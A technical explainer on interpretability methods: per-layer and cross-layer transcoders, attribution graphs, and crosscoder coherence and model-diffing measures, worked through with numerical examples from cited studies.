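Correlation methods and crosscoders both group units that are active on the same tokens. Other researchers use the weights to calculate how much one unit adds to another's input. If that works, nobody needs to measure correlations between layers, because the correlations were only a proxy for influence.

### Transcoders

SAEs are a poor basis for this calculation. Between an SAE latent before an MLP block and one after it lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of the first latent on the second changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the block itself. It reads the block's input x and predicts the block's output y:

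f = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

This is almost an SAE, except that the target is y rather than x, so each latent stands for a step of computation. Its encoder vector determines when it is active, and its decoder vector is what it then adds to the residual stream.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They rated 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, so transcoders seem no harder to interpret than SAEs.

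### Influence as a product

Take a latent i in one layer's transcoder and a latent j in a later layer's. When i has activation fᵢ, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the stream. Latent j takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector eⱼ. Because the stream is a sum, i's share of that dot product is

direct influence of i on j = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so only fᵢ depends on the text. An ablation on one prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but not whether English surnames would do the same. With the weights, researchers can check a whole vocabulary at once. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small, and the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "zyk".

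The earlier example of persistence shows how this differs from correlation. Units a and b both read the place-name feature f, each with its own noise, and correlated at 0.80 without any influence between them. Suppose the stream has four dimensions. The first contains f, with variance 1, and the next two contain the noise terms, with variance 0.25 each. Both units are latents that are always active, so the ReLU changes nothing:

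- encoder of a: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- encoder of b: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- decoder of a: (0, 0, 0, 1)

The dot product of a's decoder and b's encoder is 0, so a has no direct influence on b, whatever their correlation. If a's decoder were (0.2, 0, 0, 1), the dot product would be 0.2, and an activation of 3 on a would add 0.6 to b, but the correlation would barely change.

A product of zero rules out only direct influence. Latent a may still activate a third latent that activates b, and researchers have to follow such paths step by step. The product can also be large for two latents that are never active together, so researchers need activation statistics to get weights that describe a whole dataset.

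Influence can also pass through attention to later tokens. An attention head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix W and by an attention weight p, which measures how strongly one position attends to another. The influence along this path is fᵢ × p × (Wdᵢ · eⱼ). If a latent for Michael Jordan has activation 5 on his name, a head attends to the name with weight 0.4, and Wdᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, the latent adds 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 to a basketball latent at the later position.

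### One latent for a chain of copies

A feature that stays in the residual stream needs no further transcoder latents, because a transcoder models only what an MLP block adds. But many models seem to add the same feature again at several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the growth of the residual stream as a reason. Each block scales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so a feature of length 1 makes up a tenth of a stream of length 10 but only a fortieth of a stream of length 40. Later blocks therefore have to amplify the feature to keep it readable.

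With a separate transcoder for each layer, every amplification needs its own latent. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the pair Zagreb and Croatia and asked it for the partner of Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace this chain with one latent. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If fₖ is the list of latent activations at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP block at layer l is

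ŷₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ

where Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer l. Per-layer transcoders are the special case in which only Dₗₗ is allowed to differ from zero.

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each latent, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied its activation by a constant and by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, then applied tanh. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of active latents.

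To find the direct influence of a CLT latent on a later one, we add up its decoder vectors for the layers before the later latent, take the dot product with the later latent's encoder vector, and multiply by the earlier latent's activation. Suppose a Copenhagen latent at layer 1 has activation 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 1 to 4 have dot products of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with the encoder vector of a Denmark latent at layer 5. The direct influence is 2 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2. With per-layer transcoders, only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 would be direct, and the rest would pass through copies of the Copenhagen latent in later layers. The CLT's shorter path is easier to read, but it can leave out steps that the model takes.

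### The cost of the extra decoders

A CLT is laid out like a weakly causal crosscoder with a full dictionary at every layer, so L layers need L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, or 78 for 12 layers. With the GPT-2 sizes used earlier, the decoders have

78 × 24,576 × 768 ≈ 1.47 billion

weights. Per-layer transcoders with as many latents have 0.45 billion in total, including their encoders. An 80-layer model would need 3,240 decoder matrices.

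The decoders' total size therefore grows with the square of the network's depth, as the size of a correlation table does. In this example, the full correlation table would still be about 30 times as large as the decoders, because each row of the table has one entry per latent, while each decoder vector has one entry per dimension of the residual stream. A table of the influences between latents would be almost as large as the correlation table, but researchers can limit the calculation to the latents active on a given prompt.

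Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with two million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with five million latents and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours.

Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues describe further drawbacks of CLTs in a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Storing the activations of a billion tokens from all layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes, and a CLT has to train on all layers at once. The researchers tried to save memory by sharing the weights that write to each layer, but the resulting model performed only about as well as per-layer transcoders of the same size. Adding a linear shortcut from the input to the output made it perform as well as CLTs of the same size, though they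 were still investigating why.

### What researchers hold fixed

Influences add up only if everything between the latents is linear. Attention and normalization are not, because the attention weights and the divisor that scales the residual stream to a standard size both depend on the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on one prompt, record both, and hold them fixed at those values.

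Suppose, for example, that the stream is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from one latent and (0, 4) from another, and the model divides it by its length, 5. A third latent reads the first coordinate and gets 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second latent, the stream would be (3, 0), the divisor would be 3, and the reading would rise to 1. The second latent therefore suppresses the third, even though it writes nothing to the coordinate the third reads. If the divisor is fixed at 5, the first and second latents' influences on the third are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct reading but omit the suppression.

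Holding the attention weights fixed can remove the most interesting part of a computation. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The influences show only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. They could trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to the model's knowledge that B was correct.

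The CLT's predictions aren't perfect, so at every layer and token the researchers add the difference y − ŷ as a constant vector, called an error term. Suppose a latent receives 1.1 from other latents, 0.5 from embeddings and 0.4 from error terms. Error terms have no inputs, so a fifth of the latent's total input of 2.0 can't be traced further. When a request for malware was disguised with misspellings and random capitals, almost everything on the disguised words was error, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

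Adding the error terms makes the adjusted model's output on that prompt exactly match the original, however poor the dictionary is, so the match is not evidence that the traced influences are right.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings, the error terms and the possible next tokens, and its links are the direct influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each link, ignoring its sign, and scale each node's incoming links so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

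A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence between any two nodes over paths of every length. Keeping only the nodes that matter most for the output typically removes nine tenths of them and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### CLTs against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared both designs on an 18-layer model. They first replaced all the MLP blocks with transcoders, without error terms or fixed attention, so mistakes at one layer affected all later ones. They tested this on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT, with 10 million latents, matched the original's top prediction on 50% of them, and per-layer transcoders did worse. Half is a high match rate for such a demanding test, but the replacement model's predictions still often differ from the original's.

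The attribution graphs were also simpler and more complete with CLTs. In one example about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, partly because a latent that can write to every later layer needs fewer intermediate steps. The replacement score is more informative. It measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. If an output gets 60% of its input from one latent and 40% from errors, and that latent gets 75% from the prompt and 25% from errors, the score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. On a sentence about patent interviews, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. These are single examples, but CLTs also had higher average scores over 260 prompts.

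Both designs had 10 million latents in these examples, which favours the CLT because each of its latents has more weights. The 18-layer model has MLP blocks in 17 layers, so if the latents are spread evenly, a CLT latent has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors. A per-layer latent has two vectors, a fifth as many. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. In the joint replication, CLTs generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of weights. However, Shabalin and colleagues describe per-layer transcoders' performance as "not dramatically worse".

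An explanation can score well on these measures without being faithful, which means following the steps the model takes rather than only matching its outputs. Testing faithfulness requires interventions. One of the clearest concerns the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The attribution graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the result. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, while the same pattern would predict a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6.

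In a broader test, they ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the later latents changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. Some of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, because the intervention changes the stream along the same decoder vectors that define the direct links, and the attention weights stay fixed. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the predicted effects continue through further latents.

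The results were weaker when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its substitute, with error terms included, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' errors were smaller one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries they then grew slightly faster. So the perturbation tests don't show the clear advantage for CLTs that the graphs do.

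Attribution graphs can still identify latents that matter. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used CLTs to build two graphs for each prompt, one for the next token and one for a concept, such as toxicity, that a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the latents that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the predicted token in 92 to 100% of cases but hardly affected the classifier's score. These latents were removed together, so the experiment is better evidence for the choice of latents than for the individual links between them.

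### Proteins and images

Two studies from 2026 compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders outside language. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of ESM2-8M, a six-layer model trained on protein sequences, with each type of transcoder and kept the original attention outputs. They then tested how well classifiers could recognise protein families from the output of the last block. The average F1 score was 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with the CLT and 0.50 with per-layer transcoders. Accuracy in predicting how mutations affect a protein's function differed much less, with rank correlations of 0.50, 0.41 and 0.38 in the same order.

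Both designs had 3,200 latents per layer, of which 16 could be active at each position. But the CLT had 27 weight matrices and the per-layer transcoders had 12, so the CLT was more than twice as large. The test also favours the CLT. The classifiers' only input is the last block's output, which the per-layer transcoder rebuilds from 16 active latents, while the CLT can use 16 from each of six layers, or 96 in total. Allowing 96 active latents in the last per-layer transcoder would show how much of the large gap comes from this difference.

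Tsui and colleagues also changed latent activations to design new protein variants. By their measures of predicted quality, the CLT beat the per-layer transcoders in 71% of comparisons. But for this result they calculated the CLT's last output directly from the original model's activations at every layer, which per-layer transcoders can't do. When both kinds of transcoder ran through the layers in sequence, the figure was 61%.

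The CLT had no such lead in image recognition. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that processes an image as a grid of patches. The model classifies the image using the final vector of an additional class token. The table shows classification accuracy with the blocks in all 12 layers replaced.

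| Dataset | Original model | All tokens, per-layer | All tokens, CLT | Class token only, per-layer | Class token only, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 53.9% | 51.1% | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

When they replaced the blocks for all tokens, the CLT did slightly worse on every dataset. Replacing them for the class token alone made almost no difference with either design, but that is an easier test because the class token could still collect information from intact patches through attention.

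Chatzoudis and colleagues nevertheless prefer CLTs, because the decoders divide each predicted output into contributions from different layers. For patches, most of the contribution came from the layer itself, which is consistent with cross-layer decoders not improving accuracy. For the class token, it came from many layers. They tested these contributions by removing some of them from the prediction for the last block. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the layer with the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved it. On CIFAR-100, the two changes gave almost the same accuracy, 59.7% and 60.0%, so the ranking is weaker evidence of which layers matter there.

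The number of active latents may explain why the protein and image results differ so much. The image transcoders could use 128 latents per token at each layer, eight times as many as the protein transcoders, so the latents of earlier layers probably had less to add.

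## Do shared features really draw on many layers?

Lindsey and colleagues used the latent's decoder norm at each layer to judge how strong a feature is there. A decoder norm shows how much a latent helps reconstruct a layer, but not whether the latent's activation depends on that layer. Demou and colleagues measured both and got very different results.

### Two ways to count layers

They give each latent two scores. Norm coherence uses the latent's decoder norms N₁, …, N_L at the L layers:

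norm coherence = (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_L) / (largest N)

For functional coherence, they feed the crosscoder zeros in place of layer l and record how much the latent's activation z changes:

Sₗ = average of |z − z without layer l| / z

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (largest S)

Both scores are 1 if only one layer contributes, and L if all layers contribute equally. The table shows the calculation for a latent with an activation of 10 on one token.

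| Layer | Decoder norm | Encoder's contribution | Activation without the layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The norm coherence is 3.6/1.0 = 3.6, so the latent contributes almost equally to reconstructing all four layers. The functional coherence is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, because the activation comes mostly from layer 2.

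A latent with a functional coherence of 2 can draw on more than two layers. For example, a latent scores 2 if it gets half its activation from one layer and a fourteenth from each of seven others.

The formula can also give huge values on tokens where the latent is inactive, because Demou and colleagues add only 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If removing a layer raises a latent from 0 to 1 on one token, the relative change is 100 million, which alone adds 10 to an average over the 10 million tokens they used. The scores are therefore meaningful only if the average excludes tokens where the latent is inactive.

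### Wide decoders, narrow encoders

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and covered the residual stream at eight neighbouring layers in the middle of the model, such as layers 9 to 16 of 26 in Gemma. BatchTopK kept an average of 64 latents active per token. They trained each design once per model, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

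For Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, and functional coherence about 2. The high norm coherence can be consistent with the 18-layer experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which most decoder norms peaked at one layer. Their experiment covered the whole depth of the model, and a gradual decline over 18 layers can look nearly flat over eight.

Demou and colleagues say functional coherence is low because nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and because the loss doesn't penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

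To tie the weights together, they factorise them. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight of latent i for dimension j of the stream at layer l is

Eⱼᵢₗ = Wⱼ₁Uᵢ₁Vₗ₁ + Wⱼ₂Uᵢ₂Vₗ₂ + … + WⱼᵣUᵢᵣVₗᵣ

Each of the r terms is a pattern that combines a direction in the stream (W) with a profile over the layers (V). All latents share these patterns, and U determines how much of each pattern a latent uses. If training strengthens a pattern at layer 12, every latent that uses the pattern changes there. The main experiments use a variant called a tensor ring, in which the same layer profile can act differently for different latents.

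They also mask layers at random during training to discourage dependence on one layer. For each token, each layer's input to the encoder has a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About 34% of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸) lose at least one layer. A latent that reads only the missing layer then fails to activate, while one that reads several layers still can.

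The result is an fmxcoder, short for factorised masked crosscoder. On Pythia-410M, neither factorisation nor masking raised functional coherence by itself, but together they roughly doubled it. Some of this increase is expected, because the score measures what happens when a layer is set to zero, and masking trains the crosscoder for that situation.

Factorisation restricts the weights less than it may seem. Demou and colleagues chose the number of patterns so that the fmxcoder had as many weights as the standard crosscoder. In GPT-2 small, a latent has 768 × 8 = 6,144 encoder weights. The simpler version builds them from 5,866 patterns, and 6,144 patterns would be enough to produce any set of weights.

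Multiplying out the factors of a trained fmxcoder gives a standard crosscoder with exactly the same outputs. A standard crosscoder could therefore have done just as well, but training did not find those weights. All designs used the same learning rate and schedule, and other settings might have suited the standard crosscoder better. The experiments show that standard crosscoders trained this way have low functional coherence, but not that the architecture makes it unavoidable.

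### Better latents without higher coherence

To test whether the latents are useful, Demou and colleagues used six text-classification tasks. For each task, they picked the one latent that best separated the classes and computed its F1 score. The table shows the average F1 score and the mean squared reconstruction error.

| Model | Measure | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
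|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 | 65.7% | 67.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 | 65.0% | 47.4% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 | 64.6% | 47.0% | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 | 64.8% | 51.2% | 81.9% | 73.0% |

The F1 scores were highest without masking in all four models, although only masking raised functional coherence. In Pythia-410M, factorisation alone raised the F1 score by 27 points and left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking lowered the F1 score by 6 points. A latent evidently doesn't have to draw on many layers to detect a topic or a language.

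The SAE column is a weaker baseline than it looks. Demou and colleagues call it a per-layer baseline, but its scores are identical to those in *PolySAE* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, who trained one SAE on a single layer of each model. In Gemma 2 2B that was layer 19, which the crosscoder doesn't cover. Errors at different layers are hard to compare because the vectors grow with depth. The SAE's larger dictionary per layer could also explain much of the crosscoder's larger error.

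The SAE scores also depend on the sparsity rule. *PolySAE* includes SAEs trained with TopK, which keeps exactly 64 latents active on every token. These SAEs scored 71.2% on Pythia-410M and 75.9% on Pythia-1.4B, outscoring the masked fmxcoders.

In GPT-2 small, the standard crosscoder had a slightly higher average F1 score than the SAE. This lead comes from EuroParl, a task of identifying the language of a text, where the crosscoder scored 85.0% and the SAE 67.4%. On the other five tasks, the SAE averaged 65.4% and the crosscoder 64.2%. So GPT-2 is only a weak exception to the claim that standard crosscoders do worse than SAEs.

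The F1 scores reflect only the best latent for each task. To assess the whole dictionary, Demou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each latent by the tokens that activated it most. One rating measured how strongly those tokens shared a meaning, and the other how strongly they shared a surface pattern, such as punctuation. The researchers counted only latents that rated high on one and low on the other.

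| Model | Semantic, standard | Semantic, fmxcoder | Surface, standard | Surface, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many semantic latents as the standard crosscoders. They also had more categorised latents overall, but that explains only part of the increase. In Gemma 2 2B, semantic latents made up 6% of the categorised latents in the standard crosscoder and 44% in the fmxcoder.

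These counts cover only fmxcoders with masking. Since factorisation alone gave the best F1 scores, it may also account for most of the new semantic latents. Counting them in the unmasked version would show whether it does. The researchers also caution that GPT-4o-mini does not always separate meaning from grammar.

### One layer can be enough

A latent with low functional coherence may still help to rebuild many layers, although Demou and colleagues describe such latents as localised to a layer. In their examples from the Gemma fmxcoder, latents for US states and cities or for verbs of advocacy had a functional coherence of about 7, while a latent for digits scored 1.0. But the digit latent's norm coherence was 5.8, so it helped to rebuild most of the eight layers. A token's embedding already shows whether it is a digit, and the residual stream can carry that information through the whole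 model. The encoder can read it at any one layer and gains little from the other seven.

Reading more layers can even make a latent less accurate. Suppose the stream carries a feature f unchanged, and every layer adds independent noise with variance 0.25:

x₁ = f + n₁

x₂ = f + n₁ + n₂

Reading f from x₁ gives an error with variance 0.25. The average of x₁ and x₂ is f + n₁ + n₂/2, so its error variance is 0.25 + 0.25/4 = 0.31. The second layer contains nothing about f that the first lacks, so the best encoder reads only the first, but the decoder still has to rebuild f at both. With eight layers instead of two, this latent would have a norm coherence of 8 and a functional coherence of 1, and it would represent the feature correctly.

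Functional coherence can also be low for a feature that several layers build together. After the last of these layers, the residual stream contains the whole feature, so the encoder can read it there. A test for cross-layer superposition would have to examine what each layer adds to the stream.

A low functional coherence score is not a fault in itself. Weakly causal crosscoders score exactly 1 by design, because each latent reads from only one layer, and Lindsey and colleagues found them promising for circuit analysis.

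The size of the activations may also influence which layer a latent reads from. Lawson and colleagues avoided plain squared error for their multi-layer SAEs because it would favour the layers with the longest vectors, usually the later ones. Demou and colleagues average plain squared errors over the layers. Unless the layers are first scaled to match, an encoder weight of a given size has more effect at a late layer than at an early one, and zeroing a late layer has more effect than zeroing an early one.

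The gap between the two scores is not always harmless. Because the layers' weights are independent, a latent may read one feature at one layer and rebuild a different feature at another, as long as the two tend to occur together. For example, a latent could read "city" at layer 9 and rebuild "country" at layer 14. It would have the same scores as the digit latent without representing one persistent feature, so we can't use either score to distinguish the two cases.

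### How a sparsity penalty can hide a shared feature

Decoder norms can be misleading in the opposite way in crosscoders trained on two models. Dumas and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the summed-norm penalty, 3,176 latents seemed to exist only in the chat model because they had almost no decoder norm in the base model, but most of them failed a closer test of whether they were specific to the chat model.

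One cause is what the researchers call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1, and the penalty factor λ is 0.8. If c and b are the decoder norms for the chat and base models, the latent's share of the loss is

(1 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + 0.8(c + b)

This is smallest at c = 0.6 and b = 0, so the feature disappears from the base model's decoder. With the joined norm √(c² + b²) instead of c + b, both norms shrink in the same proportion, to 0.63 and 0.25.

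The other cause is latent decoupling, in which separate latents represent the same feature in each model. The summed penalty allows this because splitting a shared latent by model, like splitting one by layer, does not increase the penalty.

To find such cases, Dumas and colleagues take a latent's chat decoder vector d and its activation f on each token. They then calculate the factor β by which to multiply f·d so that it comes as close as possible to the base model's activation vectors y:

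β = Σ f(d · y) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

The sums run over tokens. Dividing β by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.4, even though the base decoder norm is 0. Applying the same method to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes shrinkage, which leaves the feature in the base model's error, from decoupling, which leaves it in the reconstruction.

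Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely removed both faults. To test whether the latents matter to the chat model's behaviour, Dumas and colleagues added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the summed penalty, ranking by decoder norm did not identify the latents that mattered.

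This fault can't explain the results for layers, because Demou and colleagues already used BatchTopK. If anything, BatchTopK may contribute to the wide decoders, because it favours shared latents. In an example from Dumas and colleagues, a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each of two models is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. With eight layers, a reduction of only 0.15 per layer would be enough, because the total is 1.2.

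Other comparisons of models also report too much sharing. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), the standard crosscoder loss overestimates what two models have in common when their activations differ greatly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a countermeasure from *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues. The countermeasure reserves some latents (10% in this test) for features that have the same decoder vector in both models, leaving the others free to represent differences.

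Decoder norms are still commonly used. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains with BatchTopK to avoid the artefacts of the older penalty, then assigns latents to models by their share of the decoder norm. Dumas and colleagues' experiments support this approach for two versions of one model. Decoder norms still need a similar check when they are used to compare layers.

### Testing presence and use separately

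Such a check has to distinguish the layers where the feature is present from the layers where the model uses it, because functional coherence doesn't identify either.

To test whether a feature is present at each layer, researchers could train a linear readout at each one to predict the latent's activation from that layer's vector alone, and score it on new text. Each readout needs its own direction because a feature's direction can change between layers. If all eight readouts for the digit latent succeed, the feature is present at all eight layers, even though the crosscoder reads it from only one. If only one readout succeeds and the decoder norms are high everywhere, the latent is probably reconstructing other features that occur alongside it.

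But being able to read information from a layer doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects affected the answer, even though the count was hard to read from them. In the final layers, a classifier could read the count from those parts, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in BAGEL, an image and text model. Classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, but changing the activations along the corresponding direction had no selective effect.

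Testing whether a layer uses a feature therefore requires intervening at one layer at a time. Laptev and colleagues removed a latent's closest match in an earlier part of the model and checked whether the latent switched off. This worked better than removing a random one of the five closest matches, so the matches carry causal information. But removing a feature from the residual stream also removes it from the input to every later layer, so this experiment doesn't show which of those layers uses it.

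It would help to subtract the feature only from what one layer's blocks read, leaving the residual stream unchanged. The same change would sharpen the ablations by Balcells and colleagues. The experimenter would measure how the subtraction changes that layer's output and the model's predictions, and compare this with the effect of subtracting a random direction of the same length. Several layers may be able to replace one another, so the test should also cover groups of layers. If subtracting the digit feature has a larger effect than subtracting the random direction at five of the eight layers, the model uses the feature at those five, regardless of the latent's functional coherence.

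## Does merging layers hide intermediate steps?

If a latent at layer 0 of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) helps to rebuild the output of layer 10, the model may be carrying a feature forward and strengthening it, in which case one latent summarises the process fairly. But layers 1 to 9 may turn the feature into something else that layer 10 then uses. A latent that produces layer 10's output straight from layer 0 skips those steps, and the training loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases as long as the outputs match.

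Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they compared the two kinds of transcoder on the Copenhagen prompt. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph does not show this interaction. They write that the CLT is unfaithful if the model really works this way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) goes further and argues that training rewards a CLT for skipping steps.

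### A circuit with two known steps

Lange and colleagues built a small network whose steps they knew because they had set the weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 computes four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

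g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The four values therefore add up to 2 if both XORs are true, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Only a sum of 2 makes i positive.

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
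| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer and, for comparison, per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both methods rebuilt the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for layer 1 read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the real neuron.

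With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active latents in layer 1 and eight in layer 0. Four of these each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the matching intermediate values. The CLT therefore represents the inputs as determining e to h and i separately, although the network computes i from e to h.

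A simplified version shows how a single latent can skip a step. Take the latent

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

On the first input in the table, the latent is 4 − 3 = 1. Changing any of the four inputs lowers the sum to 2 or less, so the latent is 0 on the other 15. Its decoder can add 1 to e and g in layer 0 and to i in layer 1. Twelve latents of this kind, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true, reproduce the network as a lookup table.

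### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The lookup table is also sparser than the real circuit. Suppose a CLT had one latent for each of the five neurons. Of the 16 inputs, e or f is active on 8, g or h on 8, and i on 4, so an average of 20/16 = 1.25 latents are active per input. In the lookup table, exactly one latent is active on each of 12 inputs and none on the other four, so the average is 0.75. Both have zero reconstruction error, so which one has the lower loss depends on the sparsity penalty.

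The shortcut may need many more latents, because shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing. But the penalty applies only to active latents, so a large table adds little to it if only one entry is active at a time. Once a latent at layer 0 is active, letting it write to further layers adds less to the penalty than activating another latent at those layers.

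The size of the difference depends on how the penalty combines the decoder norms. For the first input, the shortcut latent writes 1 to each of e, g and i. We can compare it with a pair of latents, one that writes e and g in layer 0 and one that writes i in layer 1.

| | Joined norm | Summed norms |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for both layers | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |
| One latent per layer | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 |

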